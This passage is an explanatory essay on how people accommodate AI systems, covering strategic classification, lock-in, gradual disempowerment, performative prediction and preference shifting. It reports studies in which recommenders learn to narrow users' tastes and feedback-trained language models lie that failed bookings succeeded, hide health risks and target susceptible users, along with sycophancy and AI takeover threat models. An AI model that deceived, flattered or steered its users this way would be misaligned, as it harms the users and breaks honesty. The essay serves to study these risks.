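| 70 | Yes | Passes | Pays 10 and passes |
| 75 | Yes | Passes | Pays 5 and passes |
| 85 | Yes | Passes | Passes |

The new threshold sorts people perfectly, because everybody at 70 or above climbs to 80 and nobody below 70 finds it worthwhile. But the person at 70, who used to pass without spending anything, now has to spend 10 units to get something worth 10. The assessor's records would show only the gain in accuracy.

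In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Smitha Milli, John Miller, Anca Dragan and Moritz Hardt call this cost the "social burden". They define it as the average amount that people who deserve to pass must spend to pass. If the deserving applicants are spread evenly between 70 and 100, the burden is zero at the first threshold. At the second, a third of them must spend an average of 5 units, so the burden is about 1.7 units per deserving applicant. Milli and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, when an assessor becomes more accurate against such behavior by tightening its rule, the burden never falls.

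The burden depends on how easy the score is to fake. If passing is worth *V* units and each extra point takes *c* units, it is worthwhile for people to climb up to *V*/*c* points, so the assessor has to raise the threshold by that much. At 5 units per point, a threshold of 72 would be enough. The applicant at exactly 70 would still spend 10 units, but far fewer people would have to spend anything, and the burden would fall from 1.7 to about 0.3. An assessor can therefore greatly reduce the burden by using evidence that is hard to fake, such as a sample of real work.

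The example assumes that coaching teaches nothing. If the applicant at 65 spent the 5 units on learning the job, she would deserve to pass at 70, and raising the threshold would shut out a qualified applicant. Similarly, a company improves its report by making the tables clearer, but not by replacing "loss" with a softer word.

It also assumes everyone needs the same effort to gain a point. Milli and colleagues show that the burden can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group when its members find it harder to change their scores, and they illustrate this with American credit scores. Suppose the test is a recorded interview and the software marks people down for its own transcription errors. An applicant who grew up speaking the variety of English it recognizes best might need 1 unit of effort per point to sound clearer, and an applicant who has to suppress her own dialect might need 2.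 If passing is worth 10 units of effort to each of them, the second applicant can raise her score by only five points. At a threshold of 80, she fails if her honest score is 72, although she deserves to pass, while the first applicant, with the same honest score, uses 8 units and passes.

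## Who pays for these changes, and can they be undone?

Suppose a city turns 200 parking spaces into pickup zones for driverless taxis, because taxis that stop in a traffic lane hold up everyone behind them. Each day, 2,000 passengers save two minutes each, and 300 other drivers each spend six minutes longer looking for a place to park. The passengers save 4,000 minutes and the drivers lose 1,800, so the change saves time overall. A florist whose customers used to park outside her shop may still oppose the change.

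| Party | What it gains | What it pays | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi company, as developer | Faster trips, more fares | Any fee the city charges | Yes, by working elsewhere |
| Passengers, as users | Two minutes a trip | The fare | Yes, if there is a bus |
| The city, which alters the street | Smoother traffic, perhaps fees | Paint, signs, lost parking income | Usually |
| Drivers and shopkeepers, who never chose the taxis | Perhaps safer streets | Time, lost customers | No |

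If a clinic answers its phone only with a voice assistant, its patients are users of the assistant, but they have no more choice than the florist. A city may also be unable to refuse. In August 2023, California's utilities commission let Waymo and its competitor Cruise expand their paid rides in San Francisco over the objections of city officials.

The city could charge the company 50 cents a ride, which would raise $1,000 a day for the people who lose out. The fee would also give the company a reason to design taxis that need less space. A company that pays little for adaptation will ask for too much of it, as the earlier break-even example showed.

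Even an agreement with the florist wouldn't prove that she had gained. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which can be less than it had before they met. Suppose the florist made $500 a day before the pickup zone and would make $400 with it. If the city will build the zone whatever she says, she is better off accepting $20 a day in compensation than refusing it. She would sign willingly and end up with $420 a day, $80 less than before the taxis came.

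### Changing the goal to suit the machine

Some harms from these changes are hard to measure. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described what he called reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". People build a system for some purpose and then come to want whatever the system does well.

One of his examples is a school test scored by a computer that could register only pencil marks in boxes, so the test left out writing. High school seniors spent much of their time practicing the kinds of questions likely to appear on it, and teachers warned the testing organization that schools would stop valuing writing if the test didn't require it. Filling in boxes neatly was a small accommodation to the machine, but it became reverse adaptation when schools began to teach what the machine could score.

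Winner found the same pattern in large organizations. After the moon landings, NASA looked for new missions that would keep its staff and equipment together. Power companies advertised appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis. He also distinguished using a technology, which includes helping decide its purpose, from merely accepting the finished product. By that standard, the taxi passengers have little more say than the florist, since they can only decide whether to ride.

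Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger made a related argument about digital technology in *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), with online contracts as one of their main examples. Hardly anyone has time to read the terms, so people learn to click "I agree" at once and get used to responding to prompts as automatically as a simple machine would. Frischmann and Selinger proposed reversing the Turing test to ask when people's behavior becomes indistinguishable from a machine's. Clicking "I agree" is a good example of a trained habit, but it doesn't show that people's goals have changed, since most of them would presumably still like fair terms.

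People's wants have always depended on what was available; nobody needed a telephone before telephones existed. Winner accepts this but argues that companies now plan and stimulate people's wants far more deliberately than ever before. His evidence is a set of examples, so it can't show how often people's goals change in this way.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites Winner's book for the view that technology develops more or less on its own and overpowers society, but Winner's position was milder. He wrote that the car still has a driver, though the driver doesn't always control it in the way people assume. The later history of school tests fits this view. People noticed what was missing from the SAT exam, and in 2005 the College Board put it back by adding a required essay. It made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most students in 2021.

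### Who gets the blame

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann observes that current discussions of autonomous vehicles are about who is responsible, whereas Winner was concerned with freedom. But blame is also a burden, and it can fall on someone who had little control over what happened.

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, but this protects the system instead of the person.

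In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in planes that mainly needed monitoring. One of them raised the nose, and the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. American headlines emphasized the pilots' mistakes. A typical report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part.

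The pilots made a fatal mistake, but Elish argues that years of automated flying had made it more likely, because people lose skills they don't practice and respond badly when they suddenly have to take over. American regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does.

In other accidents, the operator escapes blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that they had received no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. The operators could not see the fault, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the problem to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they could, at least in principle, have prevented it.

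This describes the safety driver of the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Prosecutors decided the next year not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years of probation. She was partly at fault, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But the Volvo's own safety features were off whenever Uber's software was driving, which wasn't her decision, and they would probably have stopped the car in time.

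Elish writes about operators, but accommodations can expose bystanders to the same kind of blame, for example if a road crew forgets to log a closure and a driverless car enters the closed road. Elish chose a few well-known cases to explain the idea, so they don't show how common this is. To find out, researchers would have to compare who was blamed with who had control in every accident involving one type of system.

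### Roads, railways and containers

Many earlier machines also required people to adjust and were well worth it. Until the 1960s, dockworkers loaded most cargo piece by piece. Standard shipping containers required new ships, cranes, trucks and ports, but they made transport so much cheaper that shoppers almost everywhere benefited. But most of the dockworkers' jobs disappeared, and old ports such as London's upstream docks closed.

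In 1960, the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast accepted new machinery in exchange for a fund, worth about $5 million a year, that paid for early retirement and guaranteed a minimum income. The fund covered only fully registered workers.

Mohseni's analysis of bargaining helps explain why the employers paid. If a buyer can get the same thing from several competing groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the buyer needs it. The union represented dockworkers along the whole coast, so a shipping company couldn't avoid the union by using the next port. The pedestrians of the 1920s had no such leverage, because carmakers only needed them to stay off the road.

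Containers were a better deal than many other changes, partly because of compensation and partly because they made goods cheaper even for people who had never seen a port. The benefits therefore reached most of those who bore some of the burden. By contrast, someone who never rides in a driverless taxi may gain only a somewhat safer street. It also matters whether the old way survives. People who preferred to walk could still use the roads after railways arrived, but cars took over the space where children had played.

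People's acceptance matters for practical as well as moral reasons. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that arrangements for coordinating people work only while those people regard them as legitimate. Otherwise, people resist the arrangements, find ways around them or withdraw. If the city's drivers think the pickup zones are unfair, many will park in them, and the taxis will go back to stopping in the traffic lane.

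Roads and shipping containers left most people better off, which is a good answer to anyone who opposes all accommodation. But it is a weak argument for any particular change, because it leaves out the minority who weren't better off and what they got in return. The comparison also favors successes, since people remember the machines that were worth adjusting to better than those that weren't.

### How an early lead can last

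A bad bargain matters more if people can't withdraw from it later, and a 1989 model by the economist W. Brian Arthur shows why they may not be able to. In the model, people choose one after another between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Some people prefer one technology and some prefer the other. If, by chance, enough early adopters prefer the same one, it gets so far ahead that even people who would otherwise have chosen the other adopt it.

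An early lead can also protect a technology from a better one that arrives later. Suppose that delivery robots can open the doors of apartment buildings with an old system or a new one. The old system is worth 10 units to a building's owner, plus 0.1 for every building that already has it, because more robots and repair firms support a common system. The new system is worth 15 units, plus the same 0.1 per building. The next owner's choice depends on how many buildings have the old system when the new one arrives:

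| Buildings with the old system | Value of the old system | Value of the new system | Next owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13 | 15 | New |
| 50 | 15 | 15 | Either |
| 80 | 18 | 15 | Old |

If the new system arrives after 80 buildings have the old one, each further purchase widens the gap. Once 200 buildings have the old system, it is worth about 30 units to each owner. The new system would be worth about 35 if they all had it, but an owner who switched alone would get only 15. The owners would gain only if they switched together at a cost of less than 5 units each, and if it costs more, they are right to keep the inferior system.

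The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that people often get stuck this way when a switch would be worthwhile, because somebody could usually profit by organizing it. In the example, the new system's maker could pay the 81st owner 3 units to choose it, the next owner 2.9 units, and so on. After 30 payments, totaling 46.5 units, the two systems would be equally attractive, and the new one would soon be ahead without further payments. But the old system's maker could pay owners too. And when people want to undo a change to a public street, there may be no company that would profit from helping them.

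Railways show that a coordinated switch is possible. British lines used different gauges, or distances between the rails. The Great Western Railway's broad gauge did better in speed trials than the narrower gauge most lines used, but the narrower gauge had much more track, and Parliament settled the dispute in its favor with the Gauge Act of 1846. Jedlička gives the act as an example of a single decision that set the course of an industry. The Great Western didn't convert its last broad-gauge track until 1892. In the southern United States, by contrast, railway companies moved the rails on thousands of miles of track over two days in 1886. The companies were few enough to agree on a date, and they all wanted to exchange traffic with the North.

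### Which changes people can undo

An accommodation is easiest to reverse when the people who made it can each give it up alone, as users of Palm's Graffiti alphabet could. A family that removed a rug because its robot vacuum kept getting stuck on it can put the rug back. Reversal is harder when many people have to act together, because somebody has to organize them.

Legal changes are usually cheaper to reverse than physical ones. States and cities needed only a vote to repeal their jaywalking laws, but the wide roads with few crosswalks remained. In 1986, San Francisco's voters rejected a plan to tear down the Embarcadero Freeway. The city removed it only after the 1989 earthquake damaged it, when keeping it would also have been expensive. But some physical changes, such as painted pickup zones, are cheap to remove, and a law can last for generations if a powerful group wants to keep it.

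Whether a change can be undone may therefore depend more on who benefits from it than on what it is made of. Suppose the taxi company earns an extra $2,000 a day from its pickup zones. It can afford to send a lawyer to every council meeting, while few of the 300 drivers would give up an evening to get back six minutes. The drivers might not campaign even if their total loss exceeded the company's gain. The city could address this by approving the zones for only two years and marking them with posts and paint instead of building new curbs. The company would then have to argue for keeping the zones, instead of the drivers having to argue for removing them.

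Undoing a change also requires people who still know the old way. Trivedi and colleagues describe a possible future in which young radiologists train on scans that AI has already marked, while older ones lose their skill through lack of practice. A hospital could then turn the software off in a minute, but its staff could no longer read scans as well as their predecessors did.

### Institutions that need people less

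Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar concern to whole societies. They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to defend it and officials to carry out its orders, so it has reasons to educate people and keep them reasonably content. If AI takes over this work, those reasons weaken, even if every AI system does exactly what it was told.

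Kulveit and colleagues say the closest existing parallel to a government funded by AI is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and have less need to listen to anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a future in which AI systems draft and interpret laws that suit machines so well that citizens can't understand them without AI's help. Competition makes these changes hard to resist, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. An obvious remedy is for the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but that would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

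Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But its government still taxes and employs its people, so Norway is only a partial test of what happens when a government needs neither their money nor their work. Retired people are another partial test. They do little paid work, but many governments treat them well, partly because they vote. This suggests deliberate control can protect people whose labor nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the officials who count the votes and carry out the result are still human.

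Jedlička objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes things worse and treats the public as onlookers. New machines have often provoked organized resistance, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to diverge. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they expect AI-assisted surveillance and policing to make it much harder. The Luddites failed to stop the machines, while the screenwriters won limits on the use of AI at a time when the studios still needed writers.

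In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people will agree to leave them as well off as they were before AI only if *x* < *d* + *c*. Here *x* is the share of all resources that people need to live that well, *d* is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without their help, and *c* is the harm they could do to it if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce. If people need 20 percent of resources and the AI would lose 30 percent of its output without them, such a deal is possible, although a strong bargainer may still offer less. If the AI would lose only 10 percent and people can't harm it, the deal isn't possible. Economic growth could make it possible again by reducing the share of resources people need to, say, 5 percent.

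For the case where AI remains a tool, Mohseni applies the same reasoning to the people who control it. This makes the model similar to Kulveit and colleagues' argument about governments. However, Mohseni assumes rather than shows that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable. Mohseni also considers the reply that an AI that needs nothing from people has no reason to harm them. Such an AI may leave people alone, but if it wants more land and energy, it can make them poorer just by outbidding them.

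*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people might keep control of what matters to them without directly controlling AI, much as patients can get good care from a hospital they don't run. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and cannot realistically regain it. By that definition, whether people are permanently disempowered depends as much on whether they can regain influence as on how much work they hand over.

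The evidence so far mostly concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant could distort users' beliefs or replace their judgment. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users may have changed. Users rated those cases better than average. This suggests that people won't always object when they hand over too much judgment to an assistant, but it is little evidence of whether governments will neglect people.

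Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the complexity of laws, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and labor's share of the economy, which has stayed near 60 percent in the United States for over a century. A fall in labor's share would show that the economy relies less on people's work, but not that institutions serve people less. To test that, researchers could compare governments that come to rely on taxing AI profits with those that still rely on taxing wages, and see whether the first group spends less on schools or responds less to elections. They could also check whether public offices brought back human staff when voters asked them to.

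## Can an AI system learn to change people instead of improving its own work?

In the cases so far, people made the accommodations themselves, even when they barely noticed. A system that learns from its users' reactions can also lead them to accommodate it, without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

A hypothetical music app recommends ten songs a session and, in training, earns a point for each song the listener plays to the end. People with narrow tastes finish 90 percent of the songs it picks, while people with varied tastes finish 70 percent, so the app earns 7 points a session from a listener with varied tastes. If it played her only one kind of song for ten sessions, her taste would narrow, but she would skip half the songs in the meantime. The app would earn 2 fewer points in each of those sessions and 2 more in every session afterward. It would break even after 20 sessions,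 and over 100 sessions it would earn 860 points instead of 700.

The app is now 20 percentage points more accurate with this listener, but it is no better at predicting what people like. With a new listener whose tastes are varied, it would again be right 70 percent of the time. The app can learn to narrow her taste without a plan or a concept of taste. Training only has to strengthen the choices that lead to high scores, and over enough sessions, narrowing her taste is one of them. If training counts only the current session, it doesn't reward the app for giving up 2 points now to gain more later.

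### Hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the difference between predicting people better and making them easier to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" when a system could score higher by changing its users but its training gives it no way to learn this. For example, the incentive is hidden from a recommender that learns only from the current click. Their experiments show that changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the goal stays the same.

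In one test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. Its training counted only the current round, so it should have learned not to cooperate, and with an ordinary learning method it almost never cooperated. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and many of the programs cooperated. Those that had cooperated in the past tended to have higher scores when the replacements were made, so they were more likely to be kept and copied, although no single program was learning to look ahead.

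Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a recommender for a month and keep the most successful one. Even if each version learns only from the current click, the month-long comparison can still favor a version that has changed its users.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Over 20 runs, selection among recommenders produced accurate ones sooner. It also made readers' interests change faster and further and sped up changes in who used the site. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time, which suggests that better systems are more likely to learn to change people. The researchers built the readers' reactions into the simulation, so it can't show how much real readers change.

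### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that predicts a borrower may default charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions "performative" and gives a general account of what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on data the model has influenced. Strategic classification, in which people change what an assessor sees, is a special case.

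Let *θ* stand for a model's settings, *D*(*θ*) for the data people produce when that model is in use, and *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) for the model's error on a case *z*. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about:

PR(*θ*) = E<sub>*z*~*D*(*θ*)</sub> [*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)]

A model *θ*<sub>S</sub> is stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that *θ*<sub>S</sub> produces:

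*θ*<sub>S</sub> = argmin<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>*z*~*D*(*θ*<sub>S</sub>)</sub> [*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)]

Retraining a stable model on its own data gives the same model back. A different model could still have lower performative risk, because it would have produced different data.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, but the same formula can describe readers of a news site. Without the site's influence, sports fans would click on a sports story 70 percent of the time and other readers 30 percent. The more likely the site thinks a reader is to click, the more prominently it displays the story. This raises the fans' click rate by a quarter of the amount by which the prediction for them exceeds 50 percent, and lowers other readers' click rate by a quarter of the amount by which the prediction for them falls below 50 percent.

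If the site first predicts that fans will click 70 percent of the time, they click 75 percent of the time. After retraining, it predicts 75 percent, and they click 76.25 percent of the time. The prediction and the click rate both settle at about 76.7 percent, where the model is stable because retraining no longer changes it.

Predicting that fans will click 90 percent of the time would make them click 80 percent of the time. The prediction is ten points too high, but the average squared error still falls from 0.179 to 0.170, because people who click 80 percent of the time are easier to predict than people who click 77 percent of the time. The model with the lowest error therefore exaggerates the difference between fans and other readers, which makes the actual difference larger.

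A stable model may thus not even minimize its own error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where the usual methods for finding a stable model lead to the one with the highest performative risk. Low error also doesn't mean that people are better off. If the borrower defaults but would have repaid at a lower interest rate, she and the bank have both lost, yet the bank's records show only that she defaulted as predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the truth, so an audit of its accuracy would not reveal its influence.

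Repeated retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does when the error function is well behaved and the data changes little enough in response to changes in the model. Stable models are then also close to the best one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to any method whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, including many that learn continuously.

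How much a company can gain by changing its users' behavior depends on how much power it has over them. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) separate learning, which finds patterns in how people behave, from steering, which changes how they behave. They review a measure called "performative power", which is how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. A small news site probably has little of it, because readers who tire of sports can get their news elsewhere.

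### When the system can influence its own reward

Most methods for training AI to do what people want assume those wants are fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a model in which the system's actions can change a person's state of mind, and the reward for an action depends on that state.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. Showing him nothing scores zero. If the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, its total is zero after two steps and +800 after ten. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions, each scored by how he feels at the time, should therefore convert him, even though he would have objected at the start.

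Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the system can earn more on average after the change than it ever could without the change, influencing the person is the best policy over a long enough period. The music app meets this condition because it earns 9 points a session after narrowing the listener's taste and 7 before.

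*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for the broader possibility that AI systems influence the values people will later use to judge them. Bob's approval is a small example. If surveyed after his conversion, he would report being satisfied with the system.

### Robots that steer their partners on purpose

Engineers sometimes want a machine to influence people, because a partner who keeps changing approach is hard to work with. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, trained simulated robots to get a partner to settle on one strategy. The reward was

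*R* = (1 − *β*) *R*<sub>task</sub> + *β* *R*<sub>stable</sub>

where *R*<sub>stable</sub> falls as the partner's estimated strategy changes more from one round to the next, and *β* sets how much that counts. With *β* at 1, the robot made its partner predictable and ignored the task.

In a driving simulation, a fast car had to pass a slow one with a hazard ahead in the middle lane. If the fast car moved into the left lane early, the slow driver learned to move right in the next round. Otherwise, the slow driver tried to cut it off in whichever lane the fast car had used last. The fast car learned to pass early on the left, and this was the only method tested that avoided every collision.

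The reward counts only the robot's task and the partner's consistency, so the robot would get the same reward if its partner settled into an inconvenient habit. The influence on the slow driver looks harmless because that driver also benefits from avoiding collisions. The partners were programs whose rules let the robot stabilize them, and Wang and colleagues left the question of how a robot could stabilize people to later work.

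A robot can learn this kind of steering without a special reward for predictability. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) trained robots to maximize their own reward over repeated encounters and describes influence as "a natural outcome of this optimization procedure". If a person tends to reach for the block that the robot took last time, the robot can guide the person's next choice by which block it takes now. The music app narrows its listener's taste by the same mechanism, except that the robot's designers wanted the influence.

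### Language models and user feedback

Chatbot companies can train their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which are free to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the effects of this kind of training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of the time, using feedback from users simulated by other language models.

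In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users went ahead. This is close to what the music app does, since the model got better ratings by changing what users did.

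When only 2 percent of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from hints in the conversation and target them, while treating everyone else properly. After this training, it scored the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

These results show what training can produce when some users give the wrong feedback, but the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. Williams and colleagues concede that the smoking setting is unrealistic, but argue that their findings matter as long as a small minority of real users behaves this way.

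A milder version happened in public within months, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". However, the model had learned to please users as they already were, and there is no sign that it made them easier to please.

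Developers have since disagreed about how far to trust this kind of feedback:

- *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model to predict when users would react to an answer with "Love". Across ten past updates, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate. The paper still advises against using the signal alone, because it mainly captures a positive tone.
- *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) treats feedback as a direct reflection of what users really prefer. Training a video recommender on it raised watch time by 0.6 percent in a live test.
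- *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chatbots already in public use, found user signals unsuitable as a direct training target. People often click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, and seldom after a clarifying question. Its developers used the signals only to help rank candidate answers.

The live test of the video recommender shows why evidence of changed preferences is hard to find. People may have watched more because the videos suited them better or because the app had made watching more a habit, and total watch time would rise in either case. Ratings have a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues warn that training on them could reward an assistant for weakening users' judgment, because users rated such conversations better than average.

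There is good evidence that training on feedback can teach a language model to flatter people, and simulations show that it can teach a model to steer them. Nobody has yet shown that a widely used chatbot has learned to change its users' preferences because doing so raised its reward.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A system also has to be able to change people before training can reward it for doing so. AI systems clearly can in open conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found them more persuasive than world-championship debaters and professional canvassers (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026). But Tadepalli looked for similar effects outside studies and found no evidence of them (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026).

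In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion under conditions close to ordinary use. They built a chatbot platform and, after people had used it for four weeks, randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

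The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly income by 1 percentage point, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale combining three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had encountered any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, and the share reached 60 percent. Low exposure explains only part of the gap. If the covert arguments affected only the people who encountered them, the effect on those people was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Most of these people had seen only a few brief remarks.

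The result is reassuring about a company that wants its chatbot to quietly change opinions on a chosen political issue, but less so about the music app, which can influence its listener with every song. The chatbot in the experiment followed a fixed instruction to raise the subject at most once in a relevant conversation. The experiment didn't include a system that learned from rewards, which could repeat whatever worked, on the subjects and people where it worked best.

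### Remedies and their difficulties

The simplest remedy is to reward a system only for the current session. This would stop the music app from narrowing tastes to earn points later, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses readers' trust later, and that later loss doesn't reduce the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer periods partly for this reason. There may be no length of time that removes both problems.

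Krueger and colleagues rotated their programs among copies of the same environment, so that when one program changed its environment, the next one got the benefit. This largely worked in the prisoner's dilemma game but not in the simulated news site. Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behavior to the training data, but this helped little, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

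A deeper remedy is to state whose preferences should count when preferences change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, applied here to the music listener:

| What the app should satisfy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Her taste at each moment | Rewards changing her taste |
| Her taste at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Her taste at the start | Can hold her to a taste she would have outgrown |
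| The tastes she would have had without the app | Gives up on helping her to develop better ones |
| Her taste at each moment, as long as the app doesn't alter how it develops | May leave the app almost nothing to do |
| Her taste in this session only | Still allows clickbait and makes the app less capable |
| One taste that somebody has judged to be the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every taste she could come to have, with none worse served than if the app did nothing | May permit only doing nothing |

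Relying on her taste at the start doesn't always remove the reason to influence her. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

The last answer in the table is the most cautious. It would allow a language app to teach someone Spanish if she would approve both before and after learning it. But it gives every possible version of a person a veto. Bob the believer wants conspiracy theories and Bob the skeptic doesn't, so the system may do nothing for either. A therapy chatbot could have the same problem, since some patients start out attached to the habits they came to change.

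Any useful teacher, doctor or recommender influences people, so many proposals try to separate good influence from bad. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgment by deceiving them. The distinction works well for the booking chatbot, which lied. It is harder to apply to the covert arguments about basic income, which gave people reasons but concealed why the chatbot kept offering them, or to a playlist, which offers no reasons.

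A company could measure its influence by giving some listeners random recommendations for a few months and checking whether everyone else's tastes narrowed more. Tests with fixed data can't show this because, as Trivedi and colleagues point out, a benchmark doesn't respond to the system it measures. However, the listeners in the random group would get worse recommendations, and the company would still have to judge whether any change it found was good. If a listener who used to play many genres now plays only jazz, the app may have made her less curious or helped her find the music she loves, and she may be equally happy with it in either case.

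## If people adapt until a system works, is the system aligned?

A clinic buys dictation software that gets 30 percent of its nurses' words wrong in the first year and 5 percent in the second. The software company may have retrained it on more kinds of speech, or the nurses may have learned to slow down, avoid slang and flatten their accents. The error rate is 5 percent either way, because it only compares what the nurses said with what the software wrote.

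As with the voice assistant's old requests, recordings can show which happened. Testing both versions of the software on both years' speech might give these results:

| | First-year speech | Second-year speech |
|---|---|---|
| First-year software | 30% | 15% |
| Second-year software | 10% | 5% |

In this invented case, both the software and the nurses changed. Retraining the software alone would have removed 20 points of error, and the nurses' careful speech alone would have removed 15. Together they removed only 25, because many errors would have disappeared with either change. So with the retrained software, speaking carefully removes only 5 more points. Some nurses might happily go back to talking normally if they knew that.

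Such a test shows who changed. Whether the change made the software more aligned depends on what alignment means.

### What the main definitions imply

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition, known as intent alignment, concerns an AI's motives rather than its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its user likes them is aligned, even if she wanted oranges. Learning her preference would improve its help without making it more aligned. Christiano added that the idea may not apply to very limited systems. Dictation software is probably one of them, since it isn't really trying to do anything for the nurses. By this definition, neither the retraining nor the nurses' new habits made the software more aligned.

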